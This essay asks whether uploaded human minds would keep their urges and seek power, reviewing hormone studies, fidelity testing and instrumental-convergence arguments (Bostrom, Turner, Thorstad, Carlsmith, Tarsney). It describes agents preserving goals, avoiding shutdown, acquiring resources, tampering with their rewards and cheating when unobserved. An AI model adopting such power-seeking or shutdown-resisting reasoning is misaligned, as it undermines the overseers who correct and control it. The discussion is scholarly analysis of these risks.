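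This supports Byrnes on movement and sensation, but a paralysed person's brain still receives many signals from the body. Blood carries hormones to it. The vagus nerve, which connects the heart, lungs and gut to the brainstem, runs outside the spinal cord and usually survives the injury. *The role of arousal and motivation in emotional conflict resolution* explains that high injuries do disrupt the sympathetic nerves, which help control heart rate and blood pressure. But people who cannot use their limbs can still feel hungry, so we can learn little from them about a brain that receives no chemical signals from a body.

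Hormone loss has clearer but quite specific effects. In 2013 Joel Finkelstein and colleagues used a drug to shut down testosterone production in 198 healthy men, then gave them a placebo or one of several doses of testosterone gel for 16 weeks. The less testosterone the men received, the more their sexual desire fell. In a 2004 experiment, Peter Schmidt and colleagues used a drug to suppress testosterone in 20 healthy men. The men lost some interest in sex and felt less "emotionally charged", but most other measures of mood hardly changed.

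Changes in appetite can be large. Sadaf Farooqi and colleagues gave leptin to a severely obese three-year-old boy whose body could not make it, and the amount he ate at a test meal fell by 84 percent.

Some evidence suggests that hormones also affect which possessions people want. In a study published in 2018, Gideon Nave and colleagues gave 243 men a single dose of testosterone or a placebo. The men given testosterone more strongly preferred high-status brands to others of similar quality. They also liked products more when the descriptions emphasised status, but not when they emphasised power. This was one study of one dose, and it tested extra testosterone rather than its loss. Still, it suggests that a hormone can change a man's desire to display status without making him want more power.

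These experiments changed one hormone at a time, and nobody could survive without any hormones, so predictions about an upload that has none are extrapolations. The experiments do show that an urge can change within weeks in a brain that started out the same. An upload could begin with exactly the original person's wants and lose some of them because its simulated blood had the wrong hormone levels.

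### Could a copy work like a brain and want nothing?

In *Everything and More*, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum (2022) argues that even an emulation that handled all these signals correctly might not have urges. He doesn't think the body is much of an obstacle, since anyone who could copy an entire brain could presumably also give it inputs, outputs and objects to interact with. His doubts concern functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role. A belief, for example, is a state that perception can cause and that works with desires to produce action. On this view, silicon could have beliefs if it had states that played the same role. Mandelbaum finds this reasonable for beliefs but much less so for feelings and motivation.

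Mandelbaum then asks which parts of the brain play these roles. The wiring diagram, which advocates of uploading have often hoped would be enough, leaves out serotonin, dopamine and hormones. In *C. elegans*, neuromodulators affect every neuron and synapse. To change how motivated a patient feels, doctors prescribe drugs that act on this chemistry, not on the connections. Mandelbaum sees two possible responses. A functionalist could say that the roles that matter are played below the level of neurons, in which case an upload needs far more data than its advocates suppose. A sceptic could say that feelings depend on the biological material itself, so no ordinary computer could have them.

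Mandelbaum doesn't claim that the biological view is true, but he thinks that if it were, an upload would lack feelings and so might lack desires, since wanting something seems to involve feeling a certain way. Without desires, it would have no motive to act, and nobody would know how to give it one. It might not even have beliefs, if part of what makes a state a belief is the way it combines with desires.

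His point about chemistry is convincing against anyone who would copy only the wiring, but less so against Sandberg and Bostrom, who wanted to include neuromodulators. His point about feelings is weaker as a prediction of behaviour. If feelings affect what people do, an emulation without them would behave unlike the original, perhaps by sitting idle, and the people running it would notice. If they don't, the emulation would pursue food and money just as the original did, whether or not it felt anything. Either way, it would be reasonable to regard an upload as ambitious if it consistently behaved like an ambitious person. Nobody would know whether it had urges in the strict sense of felt motivations, but this matters more for how people should treat it than for what it would do.

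### Copying a brain without understanding it

Byrnes is confident about the values of a perfect emulation but doubts that anyone could make one without first understanding how the brain works. In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023), he describes two kinds of program and expects only the second to work. The first is an enormous list of neurons, each with its measured properties and connections, which would run without anyone understanding it. The second looks like complicated machine learning code with readable names for its parts, and the numbers that fill it would contain the person's experiences, beliefs and desires.

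He contrasts this with the view of the economist Robin Hanson, who thinks the list of neurons could be enough. Hanson argues that the brain evolved to process signals reliably, so the physical features that carry those signals should be fairly isolated from the cell's other processes. Artificial ears and eyes already rely on this. If scientists learned how each kind of cell turns its inputs into outputs, they could emulate the whole brain cell by cell. Hanson expects them to learn this within a thousand years at most, so the two views differ less in practice than they seem to.

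One of Byrnes's examples is the release of milk during breastfeeding. Every few minutes, certain neurons in the hypothalamus fire together and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. Researchers knew exactly what they were trying to explain, and these cells are unusually easy to study, but they still took decades to build a model that produced the pulses from the properties of the cells. The explanation involved chemicals released from dendrites, the branches that normally receive signals.

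Another example is taste aversion. An animal that becomes sick a few hours after trying a new food will later avoid it, but it won't form the same aversion if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Neurons in the insular cortex seem to keep a chemical trace of the taste that starts within half an hour and fades over the next three to eight hours. An experimenter who recorded such a neuron for a few seconds at a time would be baffled by its behaviour. Many receptors also set off chains of reactions inside the cell that can change its learning rules or the activity of its genes over almost any length of time.

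Byrnes worries mainly that people who don't understand a circuit can't tell what is wrong with their copy of it. If they know that a group of cells should produce a pulse every few minutes, they can keep adjusting the model until it does. With only a list of parts, they have little idea which of many omissions is responsible when the simulation doesn't match the data. He adds that nobody has reproduced all the behaviour of *C. elegans* from its neurons, despite decades of data, though he says he doesn't know that work well.

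Byrnes picked these examples to support his case. They show that copying without understanding would be hard, but they don't show that it is impossible. Researchers did eventually explain the oxytocin pulses. The example still matters for urges because the hypothalamus also regulates hunger and thirst. If its circuits are unusually hard to copy without understanding them, an early emulation might reason well but have badly wrong appetites. And if Byrnes is right that a good copy requires understanding, whoever made one would also know a lot about how to edit it.

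### Testing for a missing urge

No emulation will be perfect, so somebody has to decide how good is good enough. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, define fidelity as the match between an emulation and the person whose brain was scanned. They propose testing both the network and the person. Network tests would compare firing rates, the gaps between spikes and how closely neurons fire together. These tests can catch ordinary engineering faults. For example, overly long time steps in a simulation can make neurons fire in unison when they shouldn't. Shorter steps prevent this, but halving the step roughly doubles the computing required.

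Tests of the person would cover memory, planning, language, dexterity and private recollections. The emulation's results should match the person's, even where the person does poorly, so the emulation of someone with dyslexia should have dyslexia too. Linssen and Koene consider even a comprehensive set of tests "necessary, but not sufficient".

Most of the tests they describe measure abilities. They also mention social understanding and helpfulness towards others, but they include very little that would reveal how much someone wants money, food or safety. This is a serious gap because a faulty upload might still pass such tests. The thirteen patients who became compulsive collectors after brain damage did no worse than other patients on tests of memory and planning. It would be better to add choices between money and leisure, tasks that measure how hard the upload will work for a reward and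 when it stops, and interviews with relatives, who are often the first to notice that someone has changed.

Linssen and Koene expect a person's needs, desires and goals to shift after uploading simply because their life has changed so much. They therefore suggest testing immediately after the procedure, to separate faults in the copy from the effects of its new existence. That is sensible but may be difficult in practice. Sandberg and Bostrom warn that an upload with a generic spinal cord might need months of subjective time to learn to move. It could be effectively paralysed, and quite possibly frightened, during the tests.

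Linssen and Koene think that if companies sell emulations at different prices, the cheaper ones might predispose people to mental disorders, including some that don't occur in nature.

### Three faulty copies of one man

Suppose a fifty-year-old man owns nine bakeries. He loves food, bets on horses, wants to open a tenth shop before his brother-in-law does, and has lain awake worrying about a chest X-ray. Engineers then copy his mind badly in three different ways.

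In the first attempt they copy only the cerebral cortex, leaving out the hypothalamus, most of the brainstem and the midbrain cells that release dopamine. A cortex without a brainstem would not be awake, so they also have to supply artificial signals to keep it active. This copy would almost certainly have no hunger, thirst or desperate need for air, because it lacks the cells that detect those needs. It would probably still remember the X-ray and know that cancer kills people, though we can only guess whether it would feel any dread. It might be able to explain why it had wanted a tenth bakery. But rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine don't pursue anything, and the copy would plausibly be just as passive, answering questions about the bakeries but never asking about them.

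The second attempt includes the whole brain but no hormones, so a good deal depends on what the engineers put in their place. If they set every hormone to zero, the hypothalamus would detect no leptin and respond as though he were starving, so he might be ravenous in a simulated body that needed no food. This is partly conjecture, because losing other hormones that stimulate appetite would tend to reduce his hunger. If the engineers fixed every hormone at its level on some ordinary morning, his appetite would probably be duller and change less over the day. Without testosterone, his sexual desire would very likely weaken. His rivalry with his brother-in-law might fade a little too, but that is a guess based on the experiment on status brands. There is no strong reason to expect much change in his betting or his fear of cancer, since both depend heavily on learning and belief, but nobody has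 observed a person with no hormones at all.

In the third attempt, the engineers copy all the chemistry but set the dopamine gain, the number that multiplies dopamine's effect on the cells that receive it, too high. Patients on dopamine agonists are the best available guide to what would happen, though a drug that acts on some receptors isn't the same as a higher gain everywhere. He would be most likely to lose control of his betting, because a history of gambling raises that risk in patients. He might also start to overeat or to buy things he had no use for. He might do none of this, since many patients take these drugs for years without such problems. A patient can recover by stopping the drug, but his gain would stay too high until somebody found the error.

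The effect on his wish to survive is much harder to guess, so these two possibilities are conjecture. He might become reckless, like the rats that kept returning to an electrified rod. Drugs that block dopamine relieve psychosis, so too much dopamine signalling could conceivably make him suspicious and convince him that the engineers were planning to delete him.

The engineers would probably take longest to notice too much dopamine gain, because the uploaded man might only seem unusually energetic and could pass every test of memory and planning. They would soon see that a cortex-only copy did nothing, and a copy without leptin would complain of hunger.

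## Would an uploaded mind seek resources even without the urges?

An upload could lack greed and fear of death, either because the engineers made a mistake in the copying or because someone removed both on purpose. Suppose this happened to a historian who wants to write a history of the Danube. The book will take fifteen years, and she can't write it unless a computer is running her. She can work out from her goal of finishing the book that she has reason to stay in existence and to pay for the computer.

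### Why so many goals need time and money

Omohundro made this argument about AI systems in 2008, and Bostrom set it out more carefully four years later. In Bostrom's version, an agent with a goal that extends into the future can often improve its chances of success by acting later, provided that it still exists and still has the same goal. It therefore has reason now to protect its existence and to prevent changes to its final goals. Bostrom considers protecting the goals more basic, at least for software. The historian's book would still get written after she stopped if she handed the project to an exact duplicate, but not if she lost interest in the Danube.

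Resources such as energy, materials and computing can serve almost any purpose once technology is good enough. More computing would let a digital mind think faster, run for longer, or maintain backups and defences. Even a limited goal can give an agent a use for more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can use extra resources to keep checking that there are 32, since each check makes it slightly more certain that it has succeeded. If checking has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it never has a reason to stop. The historian could likewise keep checking her footnotes.

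That condition matters a lot, because an agent has a reason to acquire more as long as the next unit is worth more to it than the effort and resources needed to get it. When acquiring more takes little, it can be worthwhile even if the extra resources are barely useful. Bostrom's extreme case is a space probe that builds copies of itself. With one successful launch, its owner could eventually collect the resources of a large part of the universe. An owner who cared only about one planet could still use them, for example to build computers to plan how to run the planet and stronger defences to protect it.

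But Bostrom expects that agents without such technology will often find that acquiring more resources isn't worth the effort, and that rivals may have taken what was available before latecomers arrive. The argument is also weak for goals that an agent can achieve right away, and for goals that other people will reliably achieve without its help. Someone who wants above all to live simply has a reason to avoid wealth.

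### What an upload would have to pay for

An upload can't do anything unless a machine is running it, whereas a person with no money can still breathe and may find food and somewhere to sleep.

Running an uploaded mind could be expensive. Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in their 2008 roadmap that emulating individual neurons and synapses in real time would take about 10<sup>18</sup> operations per second. The Frontier supercomputer in Tennessee performs roughly that many and uses about 20 megawatts. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost $2,000 an hour, or about $17.5 million a year. Chips designed for AI do less precise arithmetic with far less energy, so the bill might be much smaller. But if an emulation also had to represent ion channels and voltages, they put the figure at about 10<sup>22</sup> operations per second, ten thousand times as many. These estimates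 are very rough, but an early upload might well be unable to support itself on an ordinary salary.

An upload could run at a hundredth of normal speed and need about a hundredth of the computing, though it would then experience less than four days in each calendar year. Its operators could also pause it and restart it later, which nobody can do for a starving person. Poverty is therefore less deadly for an upload, but still worth avoiding. An uploaded historian, for example, makes no progress on her book while paused, and she depends on somebody else deciding to restart her.

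An upload would need legal security too. No country recognises software copies of people as persons, and Idaho and Utah have passed laws that deny legal personhood to artificial intelligence. It is unclear whether those laws would cover a copied human. An upload without legal standing could not own the computer it runs on or sue a company that deleted it. It would have good reason to look for sympathetic legislators, a trust to hold property for it, and computers in more than one country. Even a mind with no political ambition could have these reasons, though its behaviour might look ambitious to an outsider. A dependable allowance of computing and a legal right to keep running would greatly weaken those reasons.

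### Counting the outcomes

A small calculation can make the claim that most goals favour staying on more precise. Suppose an agent can shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on, which lets it choose among three others. If we know nothing about what it wants, we might assume that each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one it prefers most. Staying on would then let it reach that outcome in three cases out of four. If staying on offered 99 outcomes, it would be 99 cases out of 100.

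Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved a much more general result in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and each action leads to new states with fixed probabilities. A reward function assigns each state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of acting that collects as much reward as possible. They asked which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

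Their proof swaps rewards between states. In the small example, any ranking that puts shutdown first becomes one that favours staying on if shutdown trades places with one of the other three outcomes, always the same one. Different rankings stay different after the swap, so the rankings that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour staying on. Rankings that put either of the two remaining outcomes first also favour staying on, which gives it a clear majority. Turner and colleagues showed that similar reasoning applies, under some further conditions, whenever the possibilities open to the agent after one action include a relabelled copy of those open to it after another.

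"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines power as roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each final state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that can reach only one final state can expect a reward of 1/2. With a choice of two it can expect 2/3, and with three, 3/4.

In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other situations. Turner and colleagues showed that avoiding immediate death is therefore optimal for most reward functions, even though most of these are unrelated to the game's usual score. This result applies to agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. An agent that considered only its next step might act differently.

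The original result covers only agents that act optimally in environments they can fully observe. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli) extended it to a range of less capable decision-makers. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022) summarises that work as showing that the share of possible settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake. Turner has since become much more doubtful that these results apply to real AI. In May 2023 he added a note to an older post on the theorem, *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, calling it correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". He objected that it gives a very unrealistic picture of what reward functions do in training.

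### One person's goals

An upload's goals come from a particular person, so a random ranking is a poor guide to them. An eighty-year-old widower might agree to uploading because he wants to see his grandson graduate, and want to stop after that. Once the ceremony is over, he would rank shutdown first, even though three quarters of random rankings would favour staying on. The historian would choose to stay on even if there were a hundred variations of shutdown and staying on offered only her book.

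Thorstad (2026) raises this as an objection to the theorem in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. If someone swapped the two numbers, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more rearrangements of the values that favour crime, but it doesn't make him any more dangerous.

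The count also depends on how we divide the outcomes. Suppose shutdown means storing the upload's file in Oslo, Lima or Perth, and the upload can choose which. There are now three ways to shut down and three ways to stay on, so a random ranking favours staying on only half the time, even though hardly anyone would care that much about the city. Thorstad makes the same point with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. If enough of those states involve counting sheep, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

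Counting outcomes is most useful when we have no idea what an agent wants. With an upload, we would have decades of evidence about the original person, including what relatives could tell us. But if the copying process scrambled the person's goals, that evidence would be less useful. The upload's goals would be more like a random draw, and the theorem would be more informative.

### From useful to catastrophic

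Thorstad separates three claims that discussions of instrumental convergence often run together. From weakest to strongest, they are:

1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power.
3. They would be likely to pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad accepts that money would help with many of his goals. But he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. An agent can therefore have a use for power and still not pursue it by every available means. He adds that very few people seek control over all of humanity, partly because most find the prospect unappealing.

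One possible reply from people who worry about AI is that AI systems may not have Thorstad's scruples. Engineers often reward systems for something that only roughly matches what they want, and the systems can learn the wrong goal. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in places with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He thinks that known failures of this kind fall far short of what his third claim requires, and that language models understand instructions much better than such simple systems. He told GPT-4o, an older model, to cure cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. One answer, found in Turner's thesis, is that a system may know what people want and still not be trying to do it.

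This dispute matters less for a good upload, which would share the original person's scruples as well as understand them. But defenders can also point out that robbing a bank is a very unusual way to get money, so the example does little to rule out an upload getting rich by ordinary means. An upload that thought quickly and never slept might become extremely rich through trading and consulting, without taking any single step that troubled its conscience.

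In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent, which he later raised to more than 10 percent. In a subsequent essay, he says he left instrumental convergence too vague in some of his earlier work, and he offers a way to compare these considerations by setting out what an AI would need in order to seek power dangerously.

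- **Agency.** It makes plans, acts on them, and sticks to them long enough to carry them out. It also has to consider a plan that involves taking power.
- **Motivation.** It cares about the consequences of what it does, over a long enough period to gain power and then use it.
- **Incentive.** Taking power looks better to it, all things considered, than the best alternative.

Most uploads would meet the conditions for agency and motivation without anybody intending it, since most adults make plans, care about what happens years from now, and have at some point thought about cheating. Carlsmith divides the remaining condition, incentive, into four parts: how satisfied the agent is with its honest option, how much it wants power, how much it dislikes the actions needed to get power, and how much it fears failing.

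He illustrates them with an employee who could try to steal about $10 million by hacking her company's payment system. She thinks she has a 50% chance of success, but if she succeeds she will still have to leave the country and live under another name. She might refuse because she likes her job, has little use for millions in hiding, hates lying, or is afraid of prison. An upload's situation could change several of these reasons. An upload with a secure supply of computing would have a lot to lose, but one whose owner planned to delete it next month would have almost nothing.

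Carlsmith's analysis also explains why writers worry so much about overwhelming advantages. An agent that is almost certain to succeed has little reason to fear failure, and if it has many routes to power, it can probably find one that doesn't violate its scruples. Even a mild preference for having power might then be enough to make it seek power. This seems to be the best available support for Thorstad's third claim, but it applies only to an agent in an extraordinary position. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any AI from getting into that position, and that they may well succeed.

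### Which kinds of power?

Some critics doubt that random goals would favour survival and wealth even in the modest sense of Thorstad's second claim. Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the money. To predict whether an agent will pursue something, we have to consider what the agent would have to give up and the chance of failure as well as the benefits.

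Gallow studies a hypothetical superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. He lets her have preferences about how things happen as well as how they end, so she is as likely to detest earning money as to enjoy it. In a single choice between any two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either. But with more options, or a series of choices, Gallow finds that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to choose paths that offer more choices later.

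Suppose someone offers Sia five prizes, one per day, and the game ends when she takes one. If she ranks them at random, the first day's prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she will usually wait. But having more choices later is different from staying alive. In another of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and each time she survives she gets the same choice again. Since playing leads to more possible choices, random desires make her more likely to play.

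Gallow objects to the reply, sometimes made, that a superintelligence would surely acquire resources because doing so would have so little downside for it. A downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who assumes the downsides are small is making an assumption about the agent's desires. This objection is fair when the desires are unknown, but we can make reasonable guesses about what an upload would want. If the historian hated bookkeeping, a faithful copy will hate it too, however fast it can do the sums.

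Even the bias towards keeping one's desires is disputed. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) is more sympathetic to the idea of convergence. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and of probabilities for those outcomes, that it can bring about. An agent that survives can usually still do nothing, which is all a destroyed agent can do, and it can do other things as well. Survival therefore adds options without removing any, and an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose it. Tarsney admits that this argument is somewhat idealised. For instance, an upload might not always be able to do nothing if whoever controlled its computer could force it to work.

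In most real choices, however, each option offers something the others don't. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and an agent can have one of two powers. A shield lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. A lever lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others.

An agent that is happy with everything except one disaster prefers the shield, which guarantees an acceptable result, to the lever, which leaves a 1/6 chance of disaster. But an agent that cares about only one outcome prefers the lever, which gives it a 1/2 chance of success against 1/3 with the shield. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Similarly, a contented upload might spend its money on legal protection and spare computers, while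 a frustrated one might spend it on influence. We would need to know something about the person to predict which.

The difficulty mostly disappears near absolute power, because an agent that can bring about almost any outcome doesn't have to choose between different kinds of power. Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be much more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of getting that far. It is less useful in a crowded world where no agent can get close, and where pursuing power means giving up things like "a quiet, carefree, private life". He also notes that a 50 percent chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough reason to worry.

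### How much is another million worth?

Two uploads with the same scruples and opportunities might still behave very differently if one values additional wealth more than the other. Suppose an upload has 1 unit of the wealth it uses to buy computing, and someone offers it a gamble. It will have 1,000,000 units if it wins and 0.01 if it loses.

First take an upload that values wealth in proportion, so that twice as much is always twice as good. If *p* is the chance of winning, it accepts when

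*p* × 1,000,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0.01 > 1.

This holds when *p* is greater than about one in a million. The upload will take the gamble even though it is almost certain to lose 99 percent of what it has.

An agent that values wealth by its logarithm considers each tenfold increase equally good. On this scale, its present wealth counts as 0, winning as 6 and losing as −2. It accepts the gamble when 6*p* − 2(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, when *p* is greater than 25 percent.

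| How the upload values wealth | Chance of winning it needs |
|---|---|
| In proportion to the amount | About 1 in 1,000,000 |
| By the logarithm | 25% |
| By −1 divided by the amount, so that gains soon stop mattering | About 99% |
| It already has all it wants | It never accepts |

If losing meant being left with nothing, the logarithmic upload would refuse unless it were certain to win, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. The proportional upload would hardly change its answer. So an upload can be very cautious or quite reckless about its own survival without having any particular feeling about death.

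Most people's wants seem closer to the lower rows of the table. The finding that happiness rises by a similar amount with each doubling of income fits the logarithm, and many people say they would be content with a limited fortune. But some people want money to help others. If every $5,000 saves another life, the second million lives are worth as much as the first, so a generous person might value money almost in proportion to the amount. Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and later went to prison for fraud, said he valued money this way. In 2022 he told the economist Tyler Cowen that, on certain assumptions, he would accept a bet with a 51 percent chance of creating a second Earth and a 49 percent chance of destroying this one. Unselfish people are therefore not automatically safer to upload. Their scruples may restrain them, but their larger goals give them more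 reason to take risks for power.

### Rewriting the reward

All of these arguments assume that an upload would still want things in the world. In his 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, Randal Koene suggested that a mind able to rewrite its own rewards might instead become passive. The historian normally has to finish a chapter to feel the satisfaction of finishing it. If she could edit the part of the emulation that produces this satisfaction, she could feel it without writing anything.

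Something similar happens in animals. In 1965 Routtenberg and Lindy gave hungry rats one hour a day in which they could press one lever for food or another for electrical brain stimulation. Some of the rats with electrodes in the hypothalamus chose stimulation so often that they starved.

Omohundro expected capable AI systems to protect themselves against such false rewards. An agent judges an edit by the goals it has before making it, and an edit that made the historian feel finished would leave the book unwritten. She has the same reason to refuse it that a father has to refuse a pill that would make him falsely believe his daughter was safe. This argument is convincing for people who mainly want something outside themselves, but people also want to feel better, and they don't always decide calmly. A lonely or grieving upload might make the edit on one bad evening and afterwards have no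 wish to reverse it.

Koene's suggestion is therefore most plausible for someone who cares mostly about their own feelings and can easily change them. Even that person would need the computer to keep running. If they were careful, they would want to pay for a few centuries of electricity in advance, and might spend years building up wealth before changing their feelings.

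## What stops most people from seizing power, and would it stop an uploaded mind?

Nearly everyone knows that money and influence would help them get what they want, and most adults can plan years ahead. Yet very few people have tried to take over a country. If planning gives people reasons to seek power, something must hold most of them back. Whether it would also restrain an upload depends on what it is and whether it still works in a mind that is fast, has many copies and is hard to punish.

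### Four possible explanations

The simplest explanation is that most people can't seize power. Someone who decided to rule the world would have only one body and would need thousands of helpers, most of whom would refuse. If lack of opportunity is the main thing holding people back, those who get an opportunity should often take it. In a 2020 study, Mila Versteeg and colleagues found that at least a third of the presidents who had reached the end of their permitted terms since 2000 tried to stay in office. Presidents are unusual people, since they had all worked hard to get power. But an upload that could copy itself would not need to recruit anyone, so the fact that the original person never sought power would be poor evidence of what the upload would do.

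Perhaps fear of punishment stops most people from seizing power. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take the throne. The character who tells the story thinks anyone would do the same. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Mind the Economy/Justice 117* connects this story with a large experiment by Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*. Participants sat alone at a computer and moved a circle to a red traffic light and then on to a finishing line. They started with 20 units of money and lost one every second. The instructions gave the rule that they had to wait for green, but also explained that they would earn most by moving as fast as possible. Nobody knew who they were, and jumping the light harmed no one.

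Seventy percent of participants followed a rule to wait at an imaginary traffic light. Among people who first had to answer questions about how waiting would affect their pay, 58 percent waited, although it took about half of what they could have earned. Adding penalties or consequences for other people increased the rate, but most of the rule-following occurred without them, so fear of punishment can't be the whole explanation. The sums were small, though, and people who give up a little money to follow a rule might not give up a chance to seize power.

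An early upload would be easier to punish than a person, because whoever ran the computer could pause or delete it. This would change if it had copies in several countries. The copy that committed a crime might delete itself before anyone noticed, and a court would then have to decide whether to punish the others, who might remember planning it. If the copies ran at a thousand times human speed, a month-long police investigation would give them more than eighty years of subjective time to prepare. If the original person had been honest mainly out of fear of punishment, the copies would have little reason to stay honest.

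People's wants may also level off. Most people in the lottery study by Bain and Bongiorno chose a prize of $10 million or less, and someone who would be happy with that has little reason to seize power. A single upload might be satisfied as easily. But a billion copies that each wanted $10 million would want $10 quadrillion in total, roughly eighty times what the world economy produces in a year. They might agree to share one fortune, but the original person's modest tastes don't guarantee that they would.

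The remaining explanation is that people care about others and about behaving properly. Thorstad, for example, says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. Being fast or numerous wouldn't directly weaken this motive. The motive would restrain an upload as long as copying preserved it and the upload still cared about the people it could harm.

All four restraints probably hold back most people to some extent, and in ordinary life they are hard to tell apart, even for the person they restrain. Uploading could remove some of them and leave the others, and people would learn only afterwards how strong the remaining ones were.

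### How approval reward works

Steven Byrnes thinks most people don't seize power mainly because they care about norms. He expects powerful AI to pursue its goals ruthlessly unless someone finds a way to prevent it, so he has to explain why most humans don't. In *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025), he attributes much of the difference to approval reward, a signal he traces to a few groups of cells in the hypothalamus. The existence of these groups is so far a hypothesis.

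When the treasurer of a village choir shows the accounts to the conductor, she feels good if he looks pleased and bad if he frowns. According to Byrnes, this reward signal is strongest when two people are attending to each other, as they are here. Approval from a friend or someone she admires also matters more to her than approval from a stranger. These rewards lead her to want the conductor to like her and what she does.

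The signal then spreads to situations where the conductor is absent. The treasurer, alone with the cash box, might think of taking twenty pounds, imagine what the conductor would think of her, and immediately feel bad. Byrnes suspects that most people get small rewards and punishments like this thousands of times a day and seldom notice them.

This makes her honest instead of just careful because her reward depends partly on her own thoughts, and she can't hide a plan to steal from the brain that is making it. So keeping honest accounts becomes pleasant in itself. She takes pride in it, and she thinks badly of treasurers who steal. Byrnes contrasts this with a robot whose owner secretly presses a reward button whenever he sees it following the rules. Because the robot's reward depends on what the owner can observe, Byrnes expects it to learn to want to be seen following the rules, rather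 than to want to follow them, and to cheat when it thinks nobody is looking.

Byrnes thinks approval reward also drives most long-term planning. Saving for a car, he says, usually feels good even before the purchase, because the person is proud of saving and tells friends how it is going. If he is right, people would get no such reward for working on a plan that everyone they admire would find appalling, and most would drop it long before it became practical. This may be why so few people even consider taking over the world. But Byrnes thinks approval reward also makes people seek status and credit. Among people who admire conquerors, it could encourage conquest.

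Approval reward also weakens the usual argument that agents will protect their goals. Byrnes argues that a simple planner approves of its own desires only because having them makes them more likely to be satisfied. Humans mostly approve of desires that would impress their friends and heroes if those people knew about them. People often admire someone who learns and changes, so a young man who plans to become a banker doesn't usually try to stop a year of teaching from changing his mind.

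Byrnes allows for exceptions. A person may want to impress someone in particular next year, and like any ordinary goal, this gives them a reason to keep it. Approval also affects whom people admire, and therefore what they later find admirable, which can partly fix their values in place. An upload with a weak attachment to its present goals might be less inclined to resist correction, but it would also have less protection against value drift, meaning changes in its final goals that it did not choose or would not have endorsed beforehand.

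Approval reward is one researcher's theory, though parts of it resemble other work. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that approval and disapproval have passed on norms since early in human history by acting as rewards and punishments. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the usual view that people inherit special mental machinery for norms and proposes that culture supplies much of it. If Byrnes is right about the hypothalamus, an emulation with a badly copied one might know every rule but feel no urge to obey any, rather like the patients with frontal damage who can still describe social norms. If Heyes is right, more of the motive should lie in what a person has learned, and a cruder copy might keep it.

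### Is it really 99 percent?

Byrnes says that something like 99 percent of people are intrinsically motivated to follow and enforce norms, and that the rest are sociopaths and people like them. He argues that this is why institutions work at all. If 99 percent of judges and police officers are honest, they have a fair chance of catching the rest. Checks and balances would not be enough if everyone would cheat given a safe opportunity, because the people doing the checking would cheat too.

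The 99 percent figure is a rough estimate and doesn't come from a survey. The traffic light experiment found much lower rates, but it measured something different, since a person can ignore a pointless rule about a circle on a screen and still be horrified by theft. A bigger worry is that people's respect for rules depends on what others do. The Boar's *One in four people will always follow rules* (2025) reports that only about a quarter of people in the study by Gächter and colleagues followed the rule whatever others did. Participants who saw others break it were more likely to break it themselves, though the effect was moderate. The Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *If others abide by the rule, I follow suit* (2021) describes the same tendency. So 99 percent might be about right for an orderly town but much too high for the same people after a few years of looting.

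An upload might live mostly among copies of itself. Gross and De Dreu (2020) found that people who follow arbitrary, costly rules also behave more honestly than rule-breakers and resist joining in when a partner cheats. Nobody has tested a group of copies of one person, but copies of a stubborn rule-follower would plausibly keep one another honest. Copies of someone who goes along with the crowd could end up honest or dishonest, depending on what the first few did.

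### Choosing a more convenient audience

A commenter on Byrnes's essay worried that a clever mind could manipulate an internal signal. Humans can't remove their consciences because they can't edit their own brains, but an AI with approval reward might edit its own, or find clever ways to fool the people whose approval it wanted. Byrnes replied that he also had strong concerns about whether approval reward would work in a powerful AI, but no proof that it couldn't.

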